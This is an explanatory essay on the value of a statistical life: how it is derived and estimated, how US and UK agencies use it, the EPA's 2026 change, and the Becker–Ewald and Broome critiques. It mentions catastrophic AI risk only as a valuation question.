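# The value of a statistical life and catastrophic AI risk

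## What is the value of a statistical life, and how is it used?

Governments use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money, to judge safety rules. Many of those rules prevent deaths, so analysts need a monetary value for each death avoided, which economists call the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. Over the past two decades, American agencies have used figures from about $6 million to about $14 million.

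Economists developed the value of a statistical life for hazards such as bad road junctions, factory machinery and arsenic in drinking water, where each person faces a small risk and nearly everyone survives. Some economists now apply it to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone. Whether it is suitable for that risk depends on what it measures and where it comes from.

### Adding up what people would pay

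The value of a statistical life is based on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Suppose a contaminant in the water gives each of a town's 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in the town is $10 million. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the same numbers in The New York Review of Books to explain the figure that American regulators have used.

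A statistical life is one death expected among many people who each face a small risk, whereas an identified life is that of a particular known person. Nobody in the town knows whose death the clean water would prevent, and there is roughly a 37% chance that no one would have died this year even without it. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, insist that the VSL is not the value of a human life. It is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk. The town can have a VSL of $10 million without anyone agreeing to die for that sum, just as a car can travel at 60 miles an hour without driving for an hour.

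The usual justification for judging a policy by adding up these sums is a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Hardly any policy makes some people better off and nobody worse off, so their test requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. If a filter for the town's water costs $7 million, the residents' $10 million would cover it with $3 million to spare, so the filter passes. The compensation is hypothetical, so the filter passes even if the water company's shareholders pay for it and the residents never compensate them.

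The test applies to risks before anyone knows who will die, because a person facing a 1 in 100,000 risk can perhaps be compensated, but a dead person cannot. It also counts a dollar the same whoever holds it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British manual for appraising public spending, partially corrects for this by letting officials weight an income group's gains by the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. A pound that goes to households on half the median income then counts as about £2.46. Officials must show the unweighted total next to the weighted one.

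### A looser limit and a stricter one

In an example Sunstein gives in The New York Review of Books, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is choosing between two new limits on arsenic in drinking water. The looser limit would prevent 30 deaths a year and cost $200 million, while the stricter one would prevent 40 and cost $600 million. The table shows his net benefits at $10 million a life, along with the results of the same calculation at other values.

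| | Looser limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year | 30 | 40 |
| Cost | $200 million | $600 million |
| Net benefit if VSL is $2.5 million | −$125 million | −$500 million |
| Net benefit if VSL is $10 million | +$100 million | −$200 million |
| Net benefit if VSL is $14.2 million | +$226 million | −$32 million |
| Net benefit if VSL is $20 million | +$400 million | +$200 million |

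At a VSL of $10 million, the looser limit has the larger net benefit, and the stricter one's costs exceed its benefits. In the last row, where the VSL is $20 million, both limits are better than doing nothing, but the regulator should still pick the looser one, because moving to the stricter one would save ten more lives for another $400 million, or $40 million each. An agency that asked only whether each limit's benefits exceed its costs would miss this difference. Economists recommend choosing the option with the largest net benefit, which means tightening a limit until saving the next life would cost more than the VSL.

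Every choice of limit is consistent with some range of values for a statistical life and rules out others, even if the regulator refuses to name a figure. A regulator who adopts the looser limit and goes no further has declined to spend $40 million per additional life saved, and one who keeps the old limit has declined to spend $6.7 million. Defenders of the method rely heavily on this point, but it does not show that $10 million is the right figure.

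*Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (Sunstein 2005) distinguishes three views of how far the result of a cost-benefit analysis should bind a regulator. On the strictest, the regulator must always adopt the option with the highest net benefit. A weaker view makes this a presumption that special circumstances can rebut, such as large gains to poor people. The weakest treats the analysis as one consideration among several. Practice varies but is mostly closer to the weaker views. American presidents of both parties have required the analysis for major rules, but Hubbell and Krupnick note that in many cases its results cannot form the legal basis for a decision. HM Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, since a proposal can have large benefits that nobody has valued in pounds.

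### From lost earnings to small risks

Courts and insurers had long valued a death by the income it cut off, and economists at first did the same. Life insurers still calculate a "human life value". The epidemiologist Christopher Dye describes it in his Gresham College lecture *What is a human life worth?* as the present value of everything a person could expect to earn for the family up to retirement. American courts use a similar method in wrongful-death suits, as did the fund that Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, gave each family $250,000 for the death itself and $100,000 each for a spouse and any other dependants, then added a sum for lost income, calculated on earnings of at most $231,000 a year.

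Counting lost earnings makes some sense for compensation, which aims to put the survivors back where they were, but it is a poor guide to safety policy. Retired people and stay-at-home parents have no earnings, so a rule that protected only them would be worth nothing by this method. The method also leaves out the value that the person at risk places on staying alive, which presumably doesn't depend only on salary.

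Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won the Nobel prize, changed the question in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He observed that people will send money to save a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but will barely notice if a shortage of tax revenue lets hospitals deteriorate and a few more unidentified patients die. Most public spending on safety prevents deaths of the second kind. Schelling argued that this spending buys a small reduction in risk for many people, and that the natural question is what the reduction is worth to them. Under this approach, people's earnings matter only insofar as they affect what people can pay.

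Michael Jones-Lee, a British economist, gave the idea its mathematical form in 1974. Take a person with wealth *w* who faces a probability *p* of dying in the coming period. Write u(w) for the person's utility (welfare on a numerical scale) if he lives, and v(w) for the utility if he dies. The second need not be zero, since people care what they leave to their heirs. Expected utility is then

EU = (1 − p)·u(w) + p·v(w).

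Suppose that the risk changes by a tiny amount dp. Expected utility changes by −[u(w) − v(w)]·dp, the gap between living and dying times the change in its probability. If wealth changes by a tiny amount dw, expected utility changes by [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)]·dw, where u′ and v′ are marginal utilities, the extra utility from one more dollar in life and in death. The person is exactly as well off as before when the two changes cancel. Setting their sum to zero and solving for dw/dp gives

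VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)].

The numerator is the utility a person loses by dying. The denominator is the utility of one more dollar, averaged over the chances of living and dying. In the town example, if we scale utility so that one more dollar is worth one unit, a VSL of $10 million means that the difference in utility between living and dying is 10 million units. Removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of death is then worth 100 units, or $100.

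The usual assumptions are that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person and more to the living than to the dead. Under these assumptions, the VSL rises with wealth, because a rich person has more to lose by dying and less use for an extra dollar, and both raise the ratio. The VSL also rises with the risk a person already faces. If money has no use after death, so that v′ is zero, someone with a 50% chance of dying has twice the VSL of someone who is almost sure to live. At a background risk of 1 in 100,000, this effect is negligible.

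The formula is a derivative, so it gives only the slope at the present level of risk. A person who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk would not pay $5 million to remove a 1 in 2 risk, because he doesn't have $5 million. The slope is enough for the small, separate risks that regulators usually handle, but not for a large risk that everyone shares.

### Wages, surveys and speed limits

Nobody can observe u and v, so economists estimate the slope from behaviour or from answers to questions. Most American figures come from wages. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that pay varies with the hardship of the work, and a wage study tries to isolate the part of that variation that goes with the danger of death. The economist collects workers' pay, the fatality rate in each worker's industry or occupation, and whatever else is likely to affect pay (schooling, experience, region, union membership),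 and fits an equation of the form

wage = a + b·(risk of death) + c·(other characteristics) + error.

The coefficient b is the extra yearly pay that goes with extra risk. In Sunstein's illustration, workers who face an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death earn about $600 more a year, which implies a VSL of $6 million.

A study by Joseph Aldy and W. Kip Viscusi, which Dye describes, shows how much work goes into measuring the risk variable. They used a database of job-related deaths in the United States compiled from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, workers' compensation records and safety inspectors' files. It recorded the age group and industry of each worker who died, so they could assign workers the risk for their age group and industry rather than a single average. Their estimated VSL was highest for workers between about 28 and 38, at $5 million to $6 million in 1996 dollars,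 and lower for younger and older workers.

The design assumes, questionably, that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Employers don't generally tell new roofers their odds of dying on the job, for example. Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty, loud or badly located, and if the equation leaves those features out, b includes some of the extra pay for them. People who care less about danger take the dangerous jobs, so the estimate is too low for everyone else. Sunstein cites findings that nonunion workers sometimes receive little or no extra pay for risk, and that Black workers receive much less of it than white workers. The regression alone can't show how much of these gaps is due to workers' preferences rather than the jobs and pay available to them.

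Surveys can estimate the VSL without labour market data by asking people directly what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alan Krupnick, Anna Alberini, Maureen Cropper and colleagues, 2002) reports one of the more careful surveys, conducted in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1999. A computer program explained probabilities with pictures to 930 people aged 40 to 75, checked that they had understood, and asked what they would pay for a product that cut their chance of dying over the next ten years. Their answers implied a VSL between 1.2 million and 3.8 million Canadian dollars.

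The width of that range is a problem for the method. Some respondents considered a cut in risk of 1 in 1,000 and others a cut of 5 in 1,000. For risks this small, theory predicts that the second group would pay nearly five times as much. On these figures they would pay only about 1.6 times as much, so the larger cut produced the smaller VSL. People seem to understand that a larger reduction is better but have little sense of how much better. Respondents also don't have to pay the sum they name, so they may not mean it. HM Treasury tells officials to use surveys of this kind only where they lack robust evidence from real choices. Yet its own example of survey evidence in government use is the value of a year in good health, which much of British health appraisal relies on.

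Economists also estimate the value of a statistical life from choices outside the labour market. In 1987 the federal government let American states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, in work that Dye also reports, treated this as an experiment. Where states raised the limit, average speeds rose by about two miles an hour, or 3.5%, and fatality rates by about 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. A state that raised the limit must have valued the time saved at least as highly as the life lost, so $1.54 million is an upper bound on the value those states put on a life. That is under a third of what Aldy and Viscusi found at the peak age for roughly the same period. The comparison isn't quite fair, because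 legislators rather than drivers made this choice, and the states that raised the limit may have been the ones that cared least about the deaths. Still, it is a reason to hesitate before treating the wage figures as the price Americans put on safety.

Selective publication also raises the average published estimate. Economists expect danger to raise pay, so a researcher whose equation yields a negative or insignificant coefficient is likely to suspect the equation, try another one, and publish the version that looks sensible. This process filters out estimates that are too low by chance but keeps those that are too high. Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles tried to correct for this in *Are Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Exaggerated?* (2012), and their correction cut the average from wage studies by 70% to 80%. Viscusi has replied with evidence that the bias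 is much smaller in American studies that use the better data on workplace deaths. A cut of 75% would turn $10 million into $2.5 million, and at that value, as the table above shows, even the looser arsenic limit fails.

Estimates also vary with the income and age of the people at risk. As the formula implies, people with higher incomes pay more for safety. Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by 5% to 7% in the United States and by about 10% elsewhere. The evidence on age is less consistent. Aldy and Viscusi found that the VSL rises with age, peaks in the thirties, and then falls, while the Ontario respondents would pay about the same at any age up to 70 and less after that. Neither pattern fits the assumption that a life is worth a fixed amount per remaining year. American agencies nonetheless use a single average for everyone, rich or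 poor, though this practice is disputed.

### The figures in official use

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; web page effective March 2026) puts the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, the highest of the American figures cited here. The department started at $2.5 million in 1993, according to its memorandum *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008), and raised the figure to $5.8 million in 2008 because of newer research. It later revised the figure again, to $9.1 million for 2012. The method has stayed the same since then, and the 56% rise to the present figure comes entirely from inflation and growth in real incomes.

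The EPA's figure was about $6.1 million when Sunstein wrote in 2005. In his later essay he gives about $10 million for American regulators generally. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, departed from the single average in April 2024, when it issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. According to PolicyRisk (2026), a service that summarises federal notices, the commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one VSL for all ages.

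For many of the same purposes, Britain uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health; a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), a written answer to Parliament in March 2025 by the Treasury minister Lord Livermore, gives the Treasury's value as £70,000 per QALY in 2020–21 prices. At that value, the death of a person with forty healthy years ahead counts as a loss of £2.8 million before any discounting of the later years, and the death of a person with five counts as £350,000. A death therefore counts for less as people get older, unlike under a flat American VSL.

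British public bodies use different values for a QALY. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), in *How should government choose between different life saving policy options*, noted that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should buy, generally applied £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, while the health department used £70,000 in its own appraisals. The figures differ partly because the lower range is meant to guide spending from a fixed health budget, where money for one patient comes out of another's care, while the higher figure is meant to express what the public would pay for health. British officials also use a "value of a prevented fatality", which is another name for the VSL. In current practice, the values of a statistical life, a life year and a QALY may not fit with one another. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and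 Health Improvements*, by economists at Newcastle and Birmingham, sets out a way to derive all three from the same individual preferences, which would make them consistent.

The official figures draw on a large literature. The latest big review, published by the OECD in 2025 and cited by Hubbell and Krupnick, covers 277 studies from 49 countries. Averaging that many studies can reduce statistical error, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

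### What the EPA stopped doing in 2026

In January 2026 several news organisations reported that the EPA would no longer put a value on lives saved by cleaner air. The New York Times' headline was *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026). The change is real, but it is narrower than the headline in one respect and wider in another.

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when it first appeared in the economic analysis for a rule on gas-burning turbines such as those in power stations. In that analysis, EPA (2026) said it is "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 means fine particles, or soot, small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants.

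In an analysis of this sort, the agency normally estimates the tons of pollution a rule will prevent, then the change in the air people breathe, then the deaths and illnesses avoided, and finally multiplies the avoided deaths by the VSL. In the turbine analysis, EPA completed only the first step. It projects that nitrogen oxide emissions will be 41 to 88 tons higher in 2027 than without the rule, and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032. It describes the health effects the pollutants can cause, including premature death, but does not estimate the number of deaths, so it could not apply a VSL. It does estimate costs in dollars, and expects the rule to save industry between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over 2025 to 2032 at its lower discount rate.

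The EPA has gone further in this document than "stopped monetising" suggests, because it has left out the number of deaths as well as their dollar value. But it denies that it has stopped considering health effects. A spokesperson told Axios for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026): "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." The EPA has promised to resume monetising once it trusts its models, and it has not withdrawn the VSL. The new policy covers only two pollutants, but those two have supplied most of the monetised benefits of American air rules, often including rules aimed at something else. According to The New York Times, the same language will go into the analyses for all proposals from the agency's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

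An older rule shows more clearly how much is now left out. When the EPA tightened its national standard for soot in 2024, it said the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. At $10 million each, 4,500 deaths come to $45 billion, so nearly all of the benefit came from the VSL. The stakes are smaller for the turbine rule. A news article, *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, reports that the agency had estimated benefits of $27 million to $92 million a year for its 2024 proposal. The agency called its earlier analysis a *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2024) and the new one an economic impact analysis, a title that, Hubbell and Krupnick explain, usually goes with a study that does not cover benefits. The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups have petitioned the agency to reconsider and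 strengthen the rule.

EPA argues that single dollar figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". It objects to a shortcut that assigns one national average benefit to each ton of pollution, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on who lives downwind. It also doubts the estimates of harm in places where the air already meets the national standard. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency had for decades published ranges, probability distributions and tests of its assumptions alongside the central figure. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. They add that expert panels have found no threshold below which soot is harmless, and that the costs are uncertain too, yet the agency still reports them in dollars.

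I think the agency most needs to answer that last reply, given how uncertain the VSL is. If the critics of the wage studies are right, the true figure could be a quarter of the official one. A regulator who believed that would have good grounds for publishing a range of $2.5 million to $10 million a life, and federal guidance already asks for ranges. Leaving deaths out of the total values them at zero, and no estimate in the dispute is that low.

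## Is a price on life an economic or a moral judgement?

The disputes over wage studies and the EPA's tables are about the size of the figure and whether to publish it. François Ewald, a French philosopher who held a chair in insurance studies in Paris, raised a more basic objection at the University of Chicago on 15 May 2013. He told Gary Becker, the Nobel laureate who had extended economics to crime, discrimination and the family, that in putting a price on a life Becker had stopped doing economics and made a moral judgement. The objection is Ewald's, though people sometimes attribute it to both men.

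Becker and Ewald had met to discuss Michel Foucault, who had devoted part of his 1979 lectures in Paris to Becker's economic theory of crime. Ewald had been Foucault's assistant, and Bernard Harcourt, who taught law and political science at Chicago, wanted to hear Becker's reaction to the lectures. *Becker and Foucault on Crime and Punishment* (Becker, Ewald and Harcourt, 2013) is an edited transcript of the discussion. Only a small part of it deals with the value of a life, using the death penalty as its example. Ewald was therefore attacking a comparison between a murderer and an innocent person, which is different from valuing a small risk in a town's drinking water.

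### Becker's case for the death penalty

Becker (2005) had set out his argument in *More on the Economics of Capital Punishment*, a post on the blog he wrote with the judge Richard Posner. He supported executing murderers only because he believed that executions deter other murders, and he thought revenge should not be a basis for public policy. If each execution prevents three murders, he argued, a government that instead imprisons a murderer for life is letting three people die, most of them innocent. He concluded that the government has a "moral" obligation (his quotation marks) to execute the murderer. Becker favoured execution even if it prevented only one murder, so that one person died either way, because the life saved would usually be "much better" than the life taken.

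This dismayed some readers, and Becker defended it in a second post. He described a man with a long criminal record who robs and kills a decent person with a spouse and several children. If executing the man would save such a victim, Becker thought the victim's life obviously counted for more. He did not see how any reasonable social policy could avoid comparing "the qualities of individual lives", and he repeated the claim in an article for the Hoover Institution.

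A little notation separates the two things his argument needs. Let *d* be the number of murders that one execution prevents, and let *m* be the worth of the murderer's life as a fraction of the victim's, so that *m* = 1 means that the two are worth the same. Leaving aside money and wrongful convictions, Becker's test approves of an execution when

d > m.

If *d* is 3, an execution passes for anyone who thinks the two lives equal, but if *d* is 1, it passes only for someone who sets *m* below 1. Becker said he would oppose capital punishment only if the deterrent effect were considerably less than one life per execution, so his own *m* must have been well below 1.

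Economists can at least try to measure *d*. Posner argued on the blog that even a 1% chance of execution should deter, since most people would pay a substantial amount to remove such a risk. He also cited a study by Hashem Dezhbakhsh, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that put *d* at 18. *Death penalty deterrence*, by Brendan Nyhan, reports that John Donohue and Justin Wolfers reanalysed the data and got a confidence interval running from 119 lives saved per execution to 82 lives lost, which is too wide to show whether executions save lives overall. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes the same two economists as finding the support for deterrence "quite weak". Becker granted that the studies were mixed, and relied partly on the observation that most people fear death. Better crime statistics would improve the estimate of *d*, but they contain no information about *m*.

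### Ewald's objection

Ewald challenged *m*. He accepted the arithmetic when one execution saves five people, then examined the case where it saves one. His argument, step by step, is as follows.

1. When an execution saves only one life, the case for it depends on ranking the murderer's life below the innocent person's.
2. That ranking is not an assessment of risk, which is what economists know how to price.
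3. The ranking condemns the murderer for the rest of his life, although nobody knows how the innocent person's future will go, or for that matter his own.
4. Other moralities rank the two differently. Ewald remembered reading in the Gospels that a sinner has the same value to God as a good person, and maybe more.
5. Economists presuppose that a price can express the value of anything. If it cannot express the value of a person's future, then economics has reached its limit here, and Becker's ranking is a moral judgement.

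Ewald qualified his conclusion with "perhaps" and allowed that one might agree with Becker that the victim's life was worth more. His objection was that Becker could not claim an economist's authority for that judgement. Yet a year earlier, according to *Becker on Ewald on Foucault on Becker* (Becker, Ewald and Harcourt, 2012), Ewald had told Becker that Foucault prized his economics because it offered a way of telling the truth about people without moral or legal assumptions.

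Ewald's appeal to unknown futures is the weakest step in his argument. Insurers price unknown futures by averaging over many people, and Becker claimed only that the life saved would *usually* be the better one. Ewald's point about the murderer is stronger. The blog posts followed California's execution of Stanley Williams, a multiple murderer who had become an influential critic of gang violence while in prison. If a man's worth depends only on what he did years ago, nothing he does afterwards can change it. Posner did consider Williams's campaigning, but as a problem of incentives. He argued that clemency would encourage other prisoners to campaign and would also weaken deterrence.

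Becker might have tried to derive *m* from consequences. The victim in his example leaves a family, and in Chicago he added that the person executed would, on the whole, have gone on to commit other crimes. Both are effects on other people, which economists can in principle estimate, but they do not support the ranking he wanted. Life imprisonment, the alternative he had in mind, already prevents most of the further crimes. If dependants determined the ranking, a murderer with five children would outrank a victim with none, which Becker presumably did not believe. Without those effects, the ranking rests only on the victim having led a decent life and the murderer not having done so. That is a claim about what people deserve, so Ewald was right to call it moral.

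### What Becker and Harcourt answered

Becker conceded that his 1968 essay on crime never mentioned capital punishment and that its theory was "agnostic" on the subject. He said that whether to use the penalty depended on how many murders it deters compared with a life sentence, what it costs, and how often courts convict the wrong person. He called the case where each execution saves one life "a tough one", and said of his own conclusion about it that "it was a judgment". But he added that a literature on the value of a statistical life "tries to measure that", and he supposed that building such measurements into his analysis would favour execution. He then considered three quarters of a life saved per execution, and a half, and admitted that he didn't know where to draw the line. He believed that most people would agree with him at one for one.

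The literature Becker mentioned can't supply *m*. It measures what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, so *m* would have to be the convict's VSL divided by the victim's. By Jones-Lee's formula, a rich murderer's life would then count for more than a poor victim's. The life of a murderer close to execution would also count for more than that of an equally wealthy victim who had been in no special danger. Becker cannot have wanted either result. Researchers could instead ask the public what it would pay to save each of them, but that would be an opinion poll on the moral question. A Slate column that works through a death-penalty calculation at $10 million a life sets the value of the average murderer's life at zero for the sake of argument.

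Harcourt supposed that an execution does save five people and costs $2.5 million, mainly in legal expenses. The government might save twenty by spending the same money on health care. By Becker's own method, nobody can support the death penalty before comparing it with everything else the money could buy, just as a regulator can't adopt an arsenic limit merely because its benefits exceed its costs. Becker agreed, and said that he could easily be convinced not to use capital punishment.

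Becker resisted Harcourt's other point, that people could do without the calculation and adopt a principle that we don't take life. Harcourt named this principle as an alternative without defending it. Becker replied that anyone who holds it must still ask why, and what the consequences are, "plus and minus", and that anyone who won't do this is "avoiding the question, not answering it".

Becker was half right. A principle needs reasons, but the reasons don't have to be a tally of consequences. The argument in Cato Unbound's *Comments on Deterrence* (2012) is that the deterrent effect of capital punishment is irrelevant until we have settled whether the penalty is just. Someone who holds that view has answered Becker's question, only without starting where he wanted to start. Ewald offered a reason of this kind in his closing remarks. Kant forbade treating a person merely as a means to other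 people's ends, and a state that executes one man in order to frighten others appears to do exactly that. Ewald accepted that one can ask how effective such a rule would be, but said that this is not the only way to compare it with Becker's. (Kant himself thought that murderers should die, because they deserved it. His rule counts against deterrence as the reason for an execution and leaves retribution standing.)

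Becker also told Harcourt that most disagreements about public policy come from different estimates of the consequences rather than different values. They were discussing the size of government, but the claim can also be applied to executions. Someone who sets *m* at 1 and someone who sets it at ½ will both approve if *d* is 18, and both disapprove if executions lead to more murders. They disagree only if *d* lies between ½ and 1. Because *d* is so uncertain, good evidence about it would probably end their disagreement. It would not persuade an opponent who rejects the test altogether, since he is against the execution whether it prevents one murder or 18.

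### Many small risks instead of two lives

Regulators who use the VSL don't have to rank a good person above a bad one. In the town with the contaminated water, each resident decides only how much removing a small risk to himself is worth. Nobody puts a value on a neighbour's life, and the filter does not kill anyone to protect the rest. Ewald's second premise is false here because the VSL is an assessment of risk by the people who bear it. Kant's rule also applies less clearly, although residents who never consented to the risk might complain if the town left the water as it was.

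Becker's charge of avoidance, however, is stronger here than it was against Harcourt. A principle against taking life doesn't help an official choose between two limits on arsenic, since neither can be expected to prevent every death. Allen and Shavell (2005) argue in *Further Reflections on the Guillotine* that all social policy decisions determine who will live and who will die. Although they were writing about the death penalty, where this claim leaves out the difference between killing someone and failing to prevent a death, it is a fair description of a safety regulator's work.

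Officials can still end up ranking people when they apply the figures to different groups. American agencies use a single average for rich and poor, which is a decision about equality that no wage study could have produced. The Consumer Product Safety Commission made another such decision when it briefly used a double value for children, and so do British officials when they count healthy years. An official who picks one of these rules is deciding whether to rank kinds of people. Ewald's objection applies to that decision, but not to what the residents said about their water.

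### From measuring preferences to prescribing policy

A measured willingness to pay does not by itself establish what a government should do. Ewald drew a similar line. He had no problem with economists studying whether a set of laws works, but he saw a problem when they recommend a policy, which he called the normative dimension, because they then compete with other moral views. Becker was open about making recommendations. In *Crime and Punishment*, which reprints his 1968 essay, Becker (1974) set out to find how many resources and how much punishment a society *should* use to enforce its laws, and the equations show where his moral premises came in.

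To begin with, somebody has to decide whose gains and losses count. Becker defined the net damage from a number of offences O as

D(O) = H(O) − G(O),

where H is the harm to other members of society and G is the social value of what the offenders gain. A burglar's profit can thus offset part of his victim's loss. Becker also included what a punishment costs the person who suffers it, along with what it costs everyone else. These are generous rules for offenders, and they fit badly with his later view that a murderer's life is worth less than other people's. Crime data support neither position.

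In the blog posts, Becker also opposed government interference with people who overeat, even if it shortens their lives, because they mainly harm themselves and should have the right to. Harcourt objected that Becker's essay took its list of crimes from the penal code, although the same calculation could apply to any behaviour, including rudeness. He suspected that a libertarian preference lay behind this restriction. Becker answered that no single essay can deal with every problem. People who write a safety rule face a similar choice about whether to count foreigners, children with no money of their own, or people not yet born.

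Adding the sums together requires another premise, about how much a dollar counts for people with different incomes. Suppose that 100,000 people on half the median income would each pay $40 to clean their water, and that people on the median income would bear the cost of the $7 million filter. The residents' total is $4 million, so the filter fails a cost-benefit test. If their dollars are multiplied by about 2.46, the British Treasury's weight for that income, the total is $9.8 million and the filter passes. Both calculations use the same preferences and differ only in how they weight people's dollars. At the 2012 session, Becker said that economics is a lot about efficiency and that he didn't think it brings in great new ideas about equity, which gives economists little standing to choose between the two totals.

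There is also the step from the total to the decision. That the residents of the first town would pay $10 million for clean water is a fact about them. That the town should therefore buy the filter follows only if governments ought to choose whatever yields the largest net sum, and no survey of the residents could show that. Becker took this step quite openly. He wanted a criterion that would weigh the damage from crime against the costs of policing and punishment, and he turned to the social welfare function, which ranks outcomes from people's levels of welfare. "One might assume", he wrote, that society has a function that measures its loss from offences. Then, because it was more convenient and transparent, he let that loss equal the total loss of real income:

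L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O.

Here C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p is the share of offences that end in a conviction, f is the cost of the punishment to the offender, and b converts that into the cost to society as a whole. The values of p and f that minimise L can then be found with calculus. Replacing welfare with income was a different kind of step. Becker gave convenience as his reason, but the change makes a dollar's loss count the same for a poor person and a millionaire.

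Nobody at the Chicago seminar mentioned AI or any other danger to everyone at once, so applying the objection to AI extends it. The part about ranking a murderer below his victim no longer applies, since extinction would kill them both. The choice of whom to count becomes far more important. Two economists could agree on the probability that AI kills everyone and on the VSL of every living person, but still give estimates of the loss that differ by a factor of thousands, because one counts only the eight billion or so people now alive and the other also counts everyone who might have lived after them. Better evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement, although Becker expected better evidence to resolve most policy disputes.

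## What else is disputed about pricing lives, and what do its defenders answer?

Other critics go further than Ewald and argue that even the prices the town's residents put on their own small risks cannot justify a policy under which people die. John Broome, a British economist who later became a philosopher, thinks those prices put a low value on deaths only because nobody yet knows who will die.

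### Certain deaths and unknown victims

*Trying to Value a Life* (Broome, 1978) uses a version of the compensation test in which the winners must actually pay the losers. Suppose a project will immediately kill someone who has no heirs to provide for. No finite sum would compensate him, because he can't use money once he is dead. The project's cost is then infinite, so it fails the test even if it would spare millions of people great suffering. Broome thought that conclusion plainly wrong. The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid it in 1969 by pointing out that governments rarely know whom a project will kill. Each person faces only a small extra risk and would accept a finite sum for it, so the analyst can add up those sums instead.

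Broome replies with cases in which this move gives absurd results. In one, the government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal without treatment, and a laboratory will report tomorrow who has it. Everyone would accept a modest sum today for the small chance of being a patient, but once the report arrives the patients will refuse any sum. The closure therefore passes if the government decides today and fails by an infinite margin if it waits. It would also pass if a computer had already put the patients' names in a sealed box and nobody had opened it. The same method ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people treat a risk of 1 in 10 million as no risk, a country of fifty million could kill five of its people at random and the method would count no cost.

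In each case, Broome says, the government doesn't know who will die but does know that the victim would turn down every offer. He concludes that the correct valuation is the one made ex post, once it is clear who has gained and who has lost, and that a valuation made ex ante, before anyone knows, is worthless where people will die. He does not claim that life is infinitely valuable. No number of roses would compensate someone for a major loss either, but that shows only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money is a better measure, but in his view it still can't measure the loss of a life. A project that kills someone may be good, but the compensation test can't determine whether it is.

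Mishan defended his method on the ground that each person knows his own interest best. Suppose a new road would give each of a town's 100,000 residents a benefit worth $150, but also an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which each would accept for $100. Every resident wants the road, knowing that on average it will kill one of them. A government that refuses to build it because the eventual victim would have objected overrules all 100,000 people, including the victim. Broome thinks it hardly matters whether anyone could remove their ignorance of who will die, but his examples get much of their force from officials who hurry a decision or leave a box unopened, whereas nobody is hiding anything about the road. A defender of Mishan can require officials to find out what they easily can and tell people, without requiring them to act as if they knew the victim's name.

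The ex post valuation also gives strange results for rules that save lives, which are most of what safety regulators write. The town's residents would together pay $10 million for the water filter. If they all knew whose death it would prevent, that person would pay everything he had, and his neighbours would pay only out of generosity. Unless he was very rich or they were very generous, the total would fall short of the filter's $7 million cost. The ex post valuation therefore puts an infinite cost on causing a known death but a fairly small value on preventing one. Broome could answer that this confirms his point about money as a measure, but that answer gives regulators no reason to prefer his valuation to Mishan's.

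This defence does not fully answer the objection. People can all prefer an option beforehand and still be wrong about which is better. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, shows this with an example in which a river is about to flood one side of a valley. Flood works would leave all the farmers modestly prosperous. Without the works, half of them will be ruined and the rest will grow rich. Each farmer is optimistic enough to expect the water on the other side, so they all oppose the works, even though the works would be better. Broome is inclined to think that the government should respect their wishes, but on democratic grounds. Unlike the residents of the town, the farmers disagree about the odds. Even so, a preference about a risk is weak evidence of what is better when people misjudge the risk, and the Ontario survey suggests that they often do. The defence also assumes that the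 people at risk share in the gains. If the road benefits only a haulage company that pays the residents nothing, they have not accepted the risk in return for a benefit.

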